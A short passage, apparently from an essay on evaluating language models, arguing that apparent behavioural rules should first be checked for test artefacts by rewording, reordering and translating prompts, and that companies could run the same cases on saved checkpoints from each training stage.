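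It makes sense to check for test artefacts first, because they are the easiest cause to rule out. The check requires no training, only retesting the same model with new wording, a different order of options and another language. If the apparent rule disappears, there is no rule to trace to training data or alignment methods.

Outsiders can't run most of this on commercial models. They can compare successive versions, but a company usually changes its data, methods and guidelines together between releases. The companies keep copies of their models from each stage of training, and could run the same set of planner cases on every copy and publish the results.
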